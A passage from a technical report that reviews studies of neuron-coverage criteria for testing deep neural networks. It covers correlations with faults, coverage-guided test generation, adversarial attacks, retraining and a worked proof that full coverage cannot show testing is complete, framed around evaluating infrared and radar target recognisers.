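| Neuron boundary coverage | 2 of 30 | −0.30 to 0.32 | 0.06 |
| Geometric diversity | 30 of 30 | 0.25 to 0.39 | 0.31 |

Individual coefficients vary so much that a supplier could find one to support almost any claim. On LeNet-1, for example, neuron boundary coverage had a correlation of −0.30 with faults for suites of 100 images and 0.32 for suites of 200. Both were statistically significant, but there is no obvious reason for a larger suite to reverse the relation. An evaluator should therefore ask for results at every suite size.

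The averages suggest a weak positive relation between coverage and faults. All 20 coefficients for top-3 coverage were above zero, which would be very unlikely if there were no relation, although the pattern did not hold on every network. The researchers could have used more suites to measure such small correlations more precisely, since each suite took less than a minute to process. Even a correlation of 0.17 would be of little practical use, because it would account for only about 3% of the variation in the fault rankings.

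The networks were also much less accurate than they needed to be. LeNet-5 usually classifies about 99% of MNIST images correctly, but in this experiment its accuracy was only 88%. The extra mistakes made the experiment easier, but the faults that remain in a well-trained network might be different.

The study does not test sign-sign coverage. When Aghababaeyan and colleagues ran the published program for it, the results on LeNet-1 differed from those in the original paper, and the program crashed on the other networks. They also left out neural coverage (NLC) and neuron path coverage. A supplier who relies on one of these three criteria cannot assume it would do better than the ones tested, but this experiment does not show that it would do worse.

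### Measuring the variety of the images instead

Geometric diversity treats each image as a list of numbers, again taken from VGG-16, and measures the volume that the lists span. With V as a table that has one row per image:

geometric diversity = determinant of (V × Vᵀ)

Suppose two numbers describe each image. Two very different images, (1, 0) and (0, 1), have a diversity of 1, while two similar ones, (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1), have a diversity of 0.01. If two images in a suite have identical descriptions, the suite's diversity is zero, so engineers must remove duplicates first. A suite must also have fewer images than each description has numbers.

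Aghababaeyan and colleagues first checked whether geometric diversity rises with the variety people can see in a set of images. They took sets of 100 images from a single class, then replaced some with images from a second class, a third and so on, keeping the total at 100. Geometric diversity rose at every step. A rival measure based on file compression did not rise consistently and took about an hour per set.

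Geometric diversity was the only measure with a significant correlation in every fault experiment. A buyer can also compute it without the supplier's training data or access to the network. But a correlation of 0.31 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in fault rankings, so a high score would not show that testing was thorough either.

One reason to be cautious about this result is that the researchers used VGG-16 both to measure diversity and to group failures into faults. A suite that is spread widely across VGG-16's features may reach more groups just because the groups come from the same features. The researchers tried to rule this out by grouping the whole test set, including images the networks got right, and found no significant positive correlation between the number of these groups in a suite and the number of faults. This is reassuring, but grouping the failures using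 features from a different network would be a more direct test.

The coefficients are also closer together than they should be. With 60 suites, random drawing alone should give them a standard deviation of about 0.12, but the 20 summarised in the table have a standard deviation of less than 0.04. Nothing in the experiment's design explains this. In preliminary work, Aghababaeyan and colleagues found no significant correlation between diversity and the number of wrong outputs, so the advantage of geometric diversity depends on how one counts faults. Someone should repeat the experiment independently before a contract relies on it.

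Coverage and geometric diversity had a significant positive correlation in only 13 of 175 comparisons. For random suites of equal size, a supplier therefore cannot use high coverage as evidence that the images are varied.

### Comparing criteria on the same tests

Another way to assess coverage criteria is to apply several of them to the same tests and see whether they agree. Usman and colleagues did this with their DNNCov tool, and the table shows some of their results for three networks on the same 10,000 MNIST test images. For sign-sign and value-value coverage, they used whole feature maps instead of single neurons.

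| Network | Accuracy | NC at 0.5 | Sign-sign coverage | Value-value coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | 90.6% | 31% | 6% | 100% |
| LeNet-4 | 89.9% | 64% | 44% | 67% |
| LeNet-5 | 92.8% | 74% | 11% | 15% |

NC ranks LeNet-5 first and LeNet-1 last, value-value coverage reverses that order, and sign-sign coverage ranks LeNet-4 first. A supplier who chose the criterion after seeing the results could therefore make any of the three networks look the most thoroughly tested.

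Usman and colleagues suggest that developers choosing between networks for the same task could favour the one with high coverage on most criteria. These figures give little support for that advice. The differences in coverage reflect the design of the networks as well as the tests, and none of the three criteria puts the networks in the same order as accuracy does. Comparing two test suites on one network removes the effect of network design, but showing which suite is better still requires counting the faults each one finds.

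### Recent results on language models

In 2026, Ren and colleagues examined whether coverage reflects failures in transformer language models, using a control that many earlier experiments lacked. For the classification tasks, they started with 5,000 texts that the model classified correctly. They then made two altered sets of the same size. In the adversarial set, small changes to letters or words made the model give a wrong answer. In the noise set, similar changes left its answer the same.

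Adding either set doubled the suite to 10,000 texts. Half the tests failed in one of the resulting suites and none failed in the other, so their coverage scores should have differed clearly if coverage reflected failures. The table shows how much coverage rose on the decoder-only models, the design used for GPT-2 and Llama.

| Criterion | Rise with noise (percentage points) | Rise with adversarial texts (percentage points) |
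|---|---|---|
| NC at 0.75 | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| KMNC, 100 sections | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 21.6 | 22.1 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 21.8 | 22.6 |

Almost all of the increase came from adding altered texts, whether or not the model got them wrong. On encoder-decoder models, the harmless texts raised neuron boundary coverage slightly more than the adversarial ones did.

Ren and colleagues give the average extra coverage from adversarial texts as 0.32% in their conclusions and 0.28% elsewhere. The averages in their results table imply about 0.23 percentage points. All three figures are tiny, but their exact values mean little because the averages include NLC, which is not a percentage.

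In five repeated samples, strong neuron activation coverage and causality-aware coverage nevertheless rose significantly more with adversarial texts on all three types of model. Coverage may therefore contain a little information about failures, but far too little for a buyer to tell a suite full of failures from one with none.

Coverage did much better at detecting a lack of variety. Ren and colleagues ran a text version of the noisy-copy experiment. They report that coverage ranked the three suites in the expected order in 26 of 33 comparisons on classification tasks, although the printed scores support only 25. On text-generation tasks, the order was as expected in 18 of 22 comparisons. NC often failed at low thresholds because it was already close to 100% for every suite.

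They also varied the number of categories. One suite had 2,500 texts from a single category, another had 5,000 from the same category, and a third had 2,500 from each of two categories. The scores rose in that order in 30 of 33 comparisons. The larger single-category suite had to score higher than the smaller one because of its size, so the comparison between the two suites of 5,000 is more informative. On the three models in the table below, strong neuron activation coverage rose much more when a second category replaced half the texts than when the single-category suite doubled in size.

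| Model | 2,500 texts, one category | 5,000 texts, one category | 5,000 texts, two categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 29.1% | 32.7% | 45.1% |
| BERT | 41.1% | 42.4% | 49.8% |
| T5 | 32.9% | 36.6% | 49.8% |

This seems to conflict with the image experiments, where coverage hardly ever correlated with geometric diversity. The networks and definitions of diversity were different, but Ren and colleagues also compared suites designed to differ greatly, such as texts from one category or from two. Random suites drawn from the same image collection differ little because they all contain a similar mix. Coverage may be able to reveal that a recogniser's test suite contains no lorries, but not which of two reasonable suites is more varied.

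### Why adversarial examples give a different answer

The changes in an adversarial example may be invisible to a person, but they can add up from layer to layer and push many neurons to unusual values. Coverage under criteria such as KMNC and neuron boundary coverage rises when neurons take these values. Adding adversarial examples to a test suite therefore increases both its coverage and the number of failures it finds, so the two appear to be related.

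A natural failure often does not increase coverage. In the earlier worked example, a photograph of an empty field gave neurons P, Q and R activations of 0.10, 0.25 and 0.30. Suppose a photograph of a snow-covered tank produces the same three values. If these neurons form the last layer before the scores, the recogniser must label the tank as background, because both photographs get the same scores. The tank photograph reveals a serious fault but adds no coverage under any criterion that counts activations in that layer, because the field photograph has already covered them. An adversarial image of a tank might give Q an activation of 1.2, which is outside its training range, and so increase coverage while revealing a fault that may never matter in service.

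Aghababaeyan and colleagues report that Li and colleagues proposed a similar explanation. Adversarial examples are common throughout the regions that coverage criteria define, so a test that reaches a new region has a good chance of finding one nearby. But natural failures are sparse, so a test suite can cover most regions and still miss them.

The language-model results support the first part of this explanation, since harmless alterations raised coverage almost as much as harmful ones. The alteration moves the activations whether or not the answer changes. Yuan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about most criteria when they tested harmlessly altered images. But Ren and colleagues did not test natural failures separately, so the evidence that coverage misses them comes mainly from the image studies.

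This may also explain why surprise coverage did poorly at predicting how many faults a suite would reveal, even though networks tend to be less accurate on surprising images. The accuracy result concerns individual images, but surprise coverage only measures how many buckets contain at least one image. Once a bucket contains an image that the network gets right, ten failures in the same bucket add nothing to the coverage. An engineer could still use surprise adequacy to decide which images to examine first.

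### What carries over to an infrared or radar recogniser

None of the networks in these experiments processed infrared or radar data. The image classifiers worked on small pictures, each showing one object or digit, and usually chose between ten labels. In infrared images, a missile's recogniser may have to find a few warm pixels in a cluttered scene, and a tank's appearance depends on whether its engine has been running and how warm the ground is. In radar images, an object can look very different from another angle, and interference produces grainy speckle. The correlations measured on handwritten digits could be higher or lower for a missile's recogniser.

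The reasoning behind this check applies to other sensors more readily than the published numbers do. Whatever the sensor, larger test suites will tend to have higher coverage and find more faults. A natural failure that produces familiar activations will add little coverage, whether the input is a photograph or a radar return. Adversarial examples will also be a poor substitute for evidence from the operating domain. Published results cannot show how strongly coverage is related to faults found for a particular recogniser, especially as Guo and colleagues found that researchers evaluate coverage in such varied ways that the field needs standard benchmarks.

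Geometric diversity also needs a separate check, because VGG-16 learned its features from ordinary photographs and they may not capture differences that matter in infrared, such as whether an engine is hot or cold. An evaluator could repeat the image-class experiment with sets of 100 infrared images, gradually adding new target types, seasons and times of day. If the score does not rise, the evaluator will need to extract the features with a network trained on infrared images.

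Finding enough failures may be the hardest part. Aghababaeyan and colleagues had more than 1,100 wrong outputs in every test set, but a recogniser that is 97% accurate would make only about 150 mistakes on a pool of 5,000 labelled images. A suite of 400 of these images would contain about 12 failures. That is enough to calculate a correlation, but each failure would appear in only about one suite in twelve, so the result could depend heavily on a few photographs taken on the same snowy afternoon. To check, the evaluator could leave out one day's images at a time and recalculate the correlation. If it changes sign, the pool is too small to show whether coverage predicts faults in that recogniser.

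## Using coverage to generate tests and retrain the network

A coverage measure can help engineers find new tests, as code coverage does, even if it is a poor guide to the quality of a finished test suite. The random suites in the previous section don't show whether this is true for neural networks, because nobody had tried to raise their coverage. Experiments give modest support for engineers' hope that raising coverage will produce tests that reveal more failures, and very little for their hope that retraining on those tests will improve the network.

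### The generation loop

Most tools that pursue coverage borrow from fuzzing, a software-testing method that runs a program on large numbers of altered inputs to see which ones make it fail. For a neural network, the loop works as follows:

1. Put some correctly classified inputs, called seeds, in a queue.
2. Pick a seed and alter it, for example by brightening, blurring or rotating the image.
3. Run the altered input through the network.
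4. If the network gives a different answer, save the input as a failure.
5. If coverage rises, add the altered input to the queue, so that later rounds can alter it again.
6. Repeat until the time or the allowance of tests runs out.

The fuzzer in *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) also queues inputs that cause failures and favours seeds previously rewarded for new coverage or failures.

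In the worked example with neurons P, Q and R, the four test images cover only P at a threshold of 0.75. If brightening the lorry photograph raises Q from 0.65 to 0.78, the loop keeps the new image because Q is now covered. If another alteration raises R from 0.30 to 0.74, the loop discards the resulting image, although a slightly larger change might have covered R. A finer measure such as k-multisection neuron coverage (KMNC) would keep that image.

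The loop also needs a correct answer for each altered input, and it reuses the seed's. That is reasonable for a slightly brighter photograph of a tank but not for one so dark that nobody could see the tank. DeepHunter, the coverage-guided tool that later studies tested most closely, therefore discards images that differ too much from the seed.

### Disagreement as a substitute for the right answer

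DeepXplore, the generator that Pei and colleagues introduced along with neuron coverage (NC), avoids the need for labels by using several networks trained for the same task. It starts with an image that they all classify alike, chooses one network, and searches for a change that increases this total:

(other networks' confidence in the original label) − λ₁ × (chosen network's confidence in it) + λ₂ × (activation of an uncovered neuron)

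The first two terms favor inputs on which the chosen network disagrees with the others, and the third favors inputs that raise coverage. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between them. DeepXplore uses gradient ascent, calculating how each pixel affects the total and changing the pixels to increase it. The user can restrict the changes to simulated lighting or to black rectangles that hide part of the scene.

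Three image recognisers might all label a photograph "tank", but after DeepXplore darkens it, two still label it "tank" and the third labels it "lorry". At least one of them must be wrong, whatever the photograph shows. Testers call a source of correct answers an oracle, and *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* calls this comparison a pseudo-oracle.

When the networks disagree, a person may still have to look at the image to tell which one is wrong. DeepXplore also misses mistakes that all three networks make. For example, if they all learned from the same summer photographs, they may all label a tank under snow as background. A supplier with only one recogniser would have to train others before using the method.

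DeepXplore's inputs achieved 34.4% higher neuron coverage than the same number of randomly chosen inputs, and 33.2% higher than adversarial examples. The search therefore raises coverage, as its designers intended, but these results don't show whether the extra coverage made the tests better.

### Pushing coverage up inside an attack

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested this by adding a coverage term to two standard methods of making adversarial examples. The Carlini-Wagner attack (CW) looks for the smallest change that makes the network's answer wrong. Projected gradient descent (PGD) looks for the change that increases the network's error most, within a fixed limit on how far any pixel may move. The modified CW attack minimises this total:

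(original attack's score) + λ × (unevenness of activations, summed over the targeted layers)

Reducing the unevenness brings inactive neurons closer to the layer's average, so more of them exceed the threshold. The researchers set λ to zero and to six values from 1 to 100,000. At a threshold of 0.2, the attacks raised NC by an average of 17% of its original value.

They generated 2,095 suites of 100 images for eight networks: four for MNIST digits, two for CIFAR-10 photographs and two for steering a car. Each suite began with equal numbers of images from every class. They then correlated NC with three properties of the altered suite:

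- **Defects:** the share of altered images that the network got wrong.
- **Naturalness:** two automatic scores. The Inception Score is higher when images are recognisable and varied. The Fréchet Inception Distance is lower when the features of the altered images resemble those of the originals.
- **Balance:** how evenly the network's answers are spread over the classes.

The balance score is the entropy of the answers divided by its maximum:

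balance = −Σ pₖ log pₖ / log C

where pₖ is the share of answers in class k and C is the number of classes. If a recogniser with three labels gives each of them equally often, balance is 1. If it answers "tank" 80% of the time and splits the rest equally, balance is 0.58.

| Property | Strong positive correlation with NC | Negative correlation with NC |
|---|---|---|
| Defects | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
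| Naturalness | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Balance | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

Harel-Canada and colleagues conclude that higher coverage leads to fewer defects being found, less natural inputs and more biased predictions. The conclusion about naturalness is best supported by their figures, since naturalness fell as coverage rose in more than two-thirds of the comparisons. In one pair of test suites, neuron coverage rose only from 29% to 33%, but the distance from the original images grew almost thirtyfold.

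The correlations with defects were mixed. At thresholds of 0.2 and above, they averaged close to zero, though most were moderately positive on one CIFAR-10 network. Raising λ had a clearer effect, as the share of images on which the attacks fooled the networks fell steadily from 65% with no coverage term to 35% at the highest setting. But adding any second objective would probably make an attack less successful at its first, and the researchers did not test an unrelated objective for comparison.

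The claim about bias rests mainly on a separate experiment, because the correlations with balance were slightly positive on average. Harel-Canada and colleagues took 300 MNIST images, 30 of each digit, that the network classified correctly. After they raised NC by about 40%, the network labelled 45% of the images as 8. (The balance score they give for this suite, 0.26, must be wrong, because the score cannot fall below 0.30 when 45% of the answers are in one class.) Images of 8s tend to activate more of this network's neurons than images of other digits do, so making other digits look like 8s to the network was an easy way to raise coverage. If tanks activate more of a recogniser's neurons than empty fields do, a generator could likewise raise coverage by pushing its images towards "tank".

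Harel-Canada and colleagues also examined images from DeepXplore and DeepTest, another coverage-guided tool. Many driving scenes had turned completely white but were still labeled with their original steering angles. The network's answer to a white image counts as a failure, even though a human driver couldn't tell from it how to steer either.

### Comparing coverage guidance with gradient attacks

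The Harel-Canada experiment altered existing attacks, whereas Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, compared DeepHunter, a purpose-built coverage-guided generator, with PGD. They used eight networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of house-number images.

DeepHunter could find adversarial examples, but its changes to images were usually larger and easier to see than PGD's. Yan and colleagues compare using such images to giving a program inputs it was never meant to accept. They also found that effective adversarial examples need not raise coverage, so a generator that keeps only coverage-raising inputs may discard useful ones.

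They then tested whether pursuing coverage improves the network. They added adversarial examples that raised coverage to the original training set, 250 at a time up to 2,500, and retrained the network on each enlarged set. If coverage worked as it is supposed to in ordinary software, each step should have made the network more robust, meaning harder to fool with small changes to its input. Coverage rose throughout, but robustness went up and down. Their measures of coverage and robustness had correlations between −0.4 and 0.4, most of them close to zero. But the added images made up only 3% to 5% of the final training sets, so any benefit might have been too small to detect.

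Yang, Shi and colleagues repeated and extended this work in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*. They added a larger network, the EuroSAT set of satellite photographs, and a faster gradient attack. They also retrained the network after every round of testing, as a developer would, and measured coverage on the latest version.

| Finding | Yan and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
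|---|---|---|
| Robustness does not rise steadily with coverage | Found | Replicated |
| Gradient attacks reveal more failures than DeepHunter | Found | Replicated (p < 0.001) |
| Retraining on gradient attacks does not fix DeepHunter's failures | Found | Replicated (p = 0.024) |
| This is because DeepHunter can rotate and blur images | Proposed | Not supported |
| Retraining lowers accuracy on ordinary images | Visible in results but not stated | Found (p = 0.002) |
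| Tests that raise coverage are better for retraining | Not tested | No significant difference |

Here p is the probability of a result at least as strong if there were no real effect.

Yang and colleagues replicated the main findings, but their results did not support the proposed explanation for one of them. Yan and colleagues had suggested that networks retrained on gradient attacks still failed on DeepHunter's inputs because gradient attacks change individual pixel values and cannot rotate or blur an image, so retraining never included those kinds of alterations. Yang and colleagues built one version of DeepHunter that could only change pixel values and another that could only apply transformations such as rotation and blur. Retraining on gradient attacks helped no more against the first version than against the second.

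The last row of the table reports the most direct test of coverage. Yang and colleagues collected altered images that the network got wrong and split them by whether they raised coverage. They then retrained networks on each group and compared them on 11 measures of quality. None of the differences was statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level (p-values ranged from 0.079 to 0.487). A larger experiment might detect a small benefit, but this one gives developers no reason to discard a failing image because it adds no coverage.

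Gradient attacks can be expected to reveal more failures, since they calculate which changes will increase the network's error. But those failures are not necessarily more relevant to a target recogniser. Blur and low contrast occur in real infrared images, while the pixel patterns of a PGD attack are unlikely to arise by accident. The failures DeepHunter finds may therefore be useful even if there are fewer of them. That would support using realistic alterations, but engineers can apply those without measuring coverage.

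### Coverage and robustness across many networks

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) ran a larger study in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*. They trained 25 networks on MNIST or CIFAR-10, then retrained each one three times, using adversarial examples from a different attack each time. This gave 100 networks in total and took more than 6,100 GPU hours.

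One measure of robustness was the CLEVER score, which estimates the smallest change to an image that could alter the network's answer. Networks with higher neuron coverage on the standard test set had slightly lower CLEVER scores, with correlations between −0.16 and −0.29. Only strong neuron activation coverage correlated positively with the score, and that correlation was weak and appeared only on CIFAR-10.

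These correlations compare networks of different designs, and a network's design affects its coverage regardless of the tests. Dong and colleagues avoided much of this problem by also comparing two changes for each retrained network, the rise in coverage from adding the adversarial examples to the test set and the change in robustness from retraining. They found no positive correlation between the two for any criterion, and the correlation was negative for top-k neuron coverage on CIFAR-10.

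They suggest that retraining differs from fixing a bug. A programmer who corrects a faulty line usually leaves the rest of the program alone, but retraining can change weights throughout the network and produce an almost new component. It may fix the failures that prompted it but introduce others. A supplier who retrains a recogniser on generated tests should therefore repeat the earlier tests on the new version, including those the old version passed.

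### Maximising coverage during training

A developer could also pursue coverage while training the network in the first place. The idea is that neurons which training seldom exercises may behave unpredictably later, and that attackers could exploit them. Piat, Fadili and Jurie (2023), in *Exploring the Connection between Neuron Coverage and Adversarial Robustness in DNN Classifiers*, trained networks to minimise:

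(error on the training data) − ν × (coverage)

where ν sets the importance of coverage. NC changes in jumps as neurons cross the threshold, which makes it hard to optimise. They therefore defined a smooth measure that is highest when each neuron's activations are spread evenly over its range.

The table shows the accuracy of three kinds of network on ordinary images and on images altered by PGD. Networks in the bottom row were trained on PGD examples, which is a standard defence.

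| Training method | SVHN: ordinary | SVHN: PGD | Fashion-MNIST: ordinary | Fashion-MNIST: PGD | CIFAR-10: ordinary | CIFAR-10: PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95% | 24% | 93% | 7% | 82% | 13% |
| Coverage-maximising | 95% | 47% | 92% | 18% | 81% | 28% |
| PGD examples | 93% | 88% | 86% | 91% | 79% | 71% |

Maximising coverage roughly doubled accuracy under PGD and barely reduced accuracy on ordinary images. This is the best result for coverage among these retraining and training experiments, but the networks still misclassified most of the attacked images. Against the CW attack, coverage training helped only on SVHN, where accuracy rose from 27% to 35%.

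Piat and colleagues describe coverage training as a slight improvement on every measure of robustness, but their tables include exceptions. When they altered images to raise coverage, the coverage-trained networks were less accurate than ordinary ones on all three datasets (58% against 81% on CIFAR-10). Combining coverage training with PGD training did not help either. On CIFAR-10, adding the coverage term to the PGD training examples cut accuracy under PGD attack from 71% to 34%.

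### When a coverage score becomes a contract target

Suppose a contract requires 95% NC for a recogniser with 1,000 neurons, and the supplier's 5,000 photographs cover 820 of them. Each image that the generation loop keeps for its coverage activates at least one new neuron, so the supplier would need at most 130 altered images to cover the remaining 130 neurons, provided suitable images exist. The suite would then meet the target, although at least 97% of it would be the same photographs that had fallen short.

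The definition of NC allows this, since even an all-white image counts if it activates a new neuron. This can happen even if the supplier doesn't intend to deceive anyone, because a generator designed to raise coverage will produce whatever images raise it most easily. In the MNIST experiment, these were images that the network classified as 8s.

A generator also gains no coverage from varying its images once they cover the neurons. Harel-Canada and colleagues imagine a driving network with one neuron that detects vehicles and another that detects stop signs. A single image containing both objects covers both neurons, so the generator never has to produce an image with only one of them.

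Aviation guidance warns engineers against writing tests just to close a coverage gap, and a coverage-guided generator automates much the same practice. The generated tests can still reveal failures, because the generator takes the expected answer from the seed input rather than from the component under test. But they also remove the gap from the coverage report, where it might have prompted someone to ask whether the photographs included snow or smoke.

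A supplier could even raise the score by changing the network. The kind of training Piat and colleagues tried spreads each neuron's activations more evenly, which would probably increase KMNC on the same photographs. If the score rose between two versions of a recogniser, a buyer could not assume that the testing had improved.

### Where guidance still helps

Coverage guidance is more useful when engineers judge it by the failures it finds and ignore the final coverage score. A fair test compares it with the same number of unguided alterations. In their language-model experiments, Ren and colleagues found 1,589 adversarial examples with 10,000 random alterations and 2,045 with guidance from three criteria combined, a gain of 4.56 percentage points (their introduction gives 3.35%, which does not match their results). Guidance from NC alone added only 15, which could be chance. Neural coverage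 (NLC) produced a much larger gain on CIFAR-10 images, as described earlier, so the benefit depends heavily on the criterion and the task.

Ren and colleagues think the loop makes a weak signal more useful. A single rise in coverage is weak evidence that an input is close to a failure, but the loop repeatedly builds on inputs that produced new activations and drops the rest. This could explain how coverage can help a search even though coverage barely differs between a test suite full of failures and one with none.

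Yan et al. (2020), a different group from the one that compared DeepHunter with PGD, found that structural and non-structural coverage complement each other. This is a reason to use neuron-based guidance alongside other ways of choosing tests.

The benefits of retraining are harder to attribute to coverage. According to Yan, Tao and colleagues, DeepXplore's developers reported accuracy gains of up to 3% after retraining on its inputs, and the developers of surprise adequacy reported gains of up to 77.5% against adversarial examples. Yan, Tao and colleagues themselves found that retraining on coverage-guided tests makes a network more robust to the kinds of alteration used in those tests, but not to PGD. Training on blurred images may well improve a recogniser that often fails on them, but the experiment by Yang and colleagues gives no sign that choosing the blurred images that raise coverage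 improves it further.

*FuzzInsight* (2026) criticises earlier generators for stopping once they find failures, with little evidence that these failures help strengthen the network. Its experiments measure robustness on generated images kept out of retraining and check that performance on ordinary inputs stays stable. A supplier who retrains a recogniser could run the same checks and also retrain a second network on an equal number of images altered without coverage guidance. If both networks do equally well on unseen photographs from the operating domain, the coverage guidance has not contributed to the improvement.

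## Judging whether full coverage can show that testing is complete

Suppose that a supplier's test suite covers every neuron in the recogniser, that every test passes, and that all the tests are real photographs rather than images generated to raise the score. The supplier might then argue that testing is complete. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Every neuron was active on at least one test.
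2. Every test passed.
3. Every input that the recogniser could receive activates at least one neuron.
4. Inputs that activate the same neuron either all succeed or all fail.

If all four are true, the recogniser never fails. A new input activates some neuron that was also active on a passing test, so the new input must succeed as well. The argument has the same form for finer criteria, which use sections or pairs of neurons instead of single neurons. It requires a score with a definite maximum, so it doesn't apply to neural coverage (NLC), which, as Kim, Humbatova and colleagues point out, has no value that counts as full.

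The coverage report supports premise 1, the test results support premise 2, and premise 3 is seldom in doubt. Suppliers rarely state premise 4, the same-unit premise, although the conclusion does not follow without it.

### The same-unit premise in testing theory

*Toward a Theory of Test Data Selection* (Goodenough and Gerhart, 1975) proved that a properly structured set of tests can demonstrate that a program has no errors. It also showed by example that running every statement, decision or path is usually not enough to show this.

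Their proof depends on two properties of a criterion, which Zhu, Hall and May (1997) explain in *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*. A criterion is reliable if the test suites that meet it either all pass or all fail. It is valid if, for every error in the program, at least one suite that meets the criterion can reveal it. If a criterion has both properties, a single passing suite that meets it proves the program correct, because any error would make some suite fail and therefore all of them.

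Researchers soon found that no computable criterion guarantees both properties for programs in general. Trying every input would guarantee both if the number of inputs is finite, but a 100 × 100 pixel image with 256 grey levels has more than 10²⁴⁰⁰⁰ possible values.

Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, examined the same-unit premise. Testers often divide a program's inputs into classes and try one or two from each. This works perfectly only if each class is homogeneous, meaning its members either all succeed or all fail.

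Perfectly homogeneous classes are easy to define. For the recogniser, all possible images could be sorted by the label it gives and by what the image shows. Three labels make nine classes, three with the right label and six with the wrong one, and the recogniser is correct exactly when those six are empty. Hamlet and Taylor call such a partition "perfectly useless for testing". A photograph of a tank that the recogniser labels "tank" shows only that one of the three correct classes has a member, not that the class of tanks labelled "background" is empty. Someone would have to prove that all six incorrect classes are empty, and testing would then be unnecessary.

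Truly homogeneous classes therefore amount to a proof of correctness, but if the classes are not homogeneous, they may not help the tester.

Hamlet and Taylor used simulations to test whether the premise only has to be roughly true. In one, they divided a program's inputs into 25 classes, most with failure rates below 5% and a few with rates above 98%, and took one test from each. These tests found at least one failure 75% of the time, compared with 66% for 25 tests drawn at random from all the inputs. Making the classes more homogeneous hardly changed the comparison. The classes gave a clear advantage only when they singled out inputs that were especially likely to fail.

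Hamlet and Taylor therefore recommend "suspicion testing", which concentrates on the parts of a program most likely to be wrong, such as a routine that has failed before or one its designer is uneasy about. For a recogniser, this might mean testing with extra photographs of any condition that was scarce in the training data. Neuron coverage (NC) instead counts every neuron equally, regardless of where failures are likely.

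### Why neurons do not sort inputs into good and bad

The classes in those simulations did not overlap, but the classes that coverage criteria define usually do. Hamlet and Taylor use statement coverage as an example. If every input that ran statement 13 failed and every input that ran statement 42 succeeded, an input that ran both would have to both fail and succeed.

The overlap is much worse for neurons. In Pei and colleagues' experiment on LeNet-5, two images of the same digit typically shared about 74 active neurons. Suppose the network misreads one image of a 7 and correctly reads another. Typically, about 74 neurons would be active on both images, and each would be a counterexample to the same-unit premise. If the premise were true, one misread image would mean that the network also misread every image sharing an active neuron with it, and every image sharing one with those, which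 in practice would be nearly all images. The premise can therefore hold only for a network that gets almost everything right or almost everything wrong.

The premise isn't strictly true of code either, since every input runs a program's first statement. But a programmer writes a branch for a group of inputs that should receive the same treatment, so a branch often corresponds roughly to a class in the requirements. An engineer can check this by reading the code. Li, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning*, attribute the usefulness of code coverage to this homogeneity among inputs that take the same branch, and to the variety of inputs that high coverage requires. They find no obvious structure in a neural network that provides the same homogeneity.

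Smaller units may not be homogeneous either. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2019) describes widespread adversarial examples. A region that contains both one of these and a correctly labelled photograph is not homogeneous, however small it is.

*DeepGini* (2019), a paper on choosing which tests to run first, reports that for some criteria about 1% to 5% of the original tests were enough to reach maximal coverage. If inputs that exercise the same unit always succeeded or failed together, the other 95% or more could reveal nothing new.

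Premise 2 is also doubtful, because a learned component usually only has to reach a required accuracy. If a neuron is active on 1,000 tests and 50 of them fail, the argument includes no rule for deciding whether that neuron has passed.

### A faulty network with full coverage

A network small enough to check by hand shows how the argument fails. It has one input, x, which can be anything from −1 to 1, and two hidden neurons:

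h₁ = ReLU(x)

h₂ = ReLU(−x)

An output neuron adds h₁ and h₂, and the network reports a target when the sum exceeds 0.5. It should report a target only when x is above 0.7 or below −0.7, so the threshold of 0.5 is too low. The test suite contains the first three inputs in the table.

| Input x | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ + h₂ | Network's answer | Required answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | target | target |
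| −0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | target | target |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no target | no target |
| 0.6 (not tested) | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | target | no target |

All three tests pass, and their coverage is full on several criteria:

- **Neuron coverage.** Each hidden neuron reaches 0.9, so NC for the hidden layer is 100% at any threshold below that.
- **On/off patterns.** At 0.9 only h₁ is on, and at −0.9 only h₂ is on. At 0 both are on, because Sun and colleagues count a sum of exactly zero as on. Both can never be off, since x and −x cannot both be negative.
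- **Sign-sign coverage.** Between the tests at 0.9 and 0, h₂ switches, h₁ does not, and the output switches, so the pair of h₂ and the output is covered. The tests at −0.9 and 0 cover the pair of h₁ and the output in the same way.

Yet the network is wrong whenever x lies between 0.5 and 0.7 or between −0.7 and −0.5, which is 20% of the range.

If zero counts as off instead of on, the three tests still produce every possible pattern and cover both pairs. If the patterns include the output neuron, two more patterns become possible, and tests at 0.3 and −0.3 cover them and also pass. With those two tests added, the suite meets even safety coverage, the criterion at the top of Sun and colleagues' ranking.

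In Goodenough and Gerhart's terms, these criteria are not reliable for this network. Two of the three tests in the suite 0.6, −0.6 and 0 fail, but the suite covers the same units as the original, so a supplier's coverage report would be the same for either.

The fault resembles the wrong limit of 500 in the aviation tutorial. An engineer could look up the correct limit in the aviation requirement, but no requirement for a target recogniser gives the activation at which an image should be classified as a tank.

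### Why finer sections do not solve the problem

If each neuron's range were divided into ten sections, full k-multisection neuron coverage (KMNC) would require a test that put h₁ between 0.6 and 0.7, and any such test would reveal this fault. Finer sections therefore help with faults of this kind, but they are certain to catch one only if they are no more than half as wide as the faulty range, and nobody knows that width beforehand.

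Other faults can go undetected no matter how fine the sections are. For example, a network might take two inputs, each from 0 to 1, that measure how hot an object is and how closely its outline matches a tank's. Each input feeds its own ReLU neuron, which passes the input on unchanged because it is never negative. The network reports a target when the two activations add up to more than 0.8.

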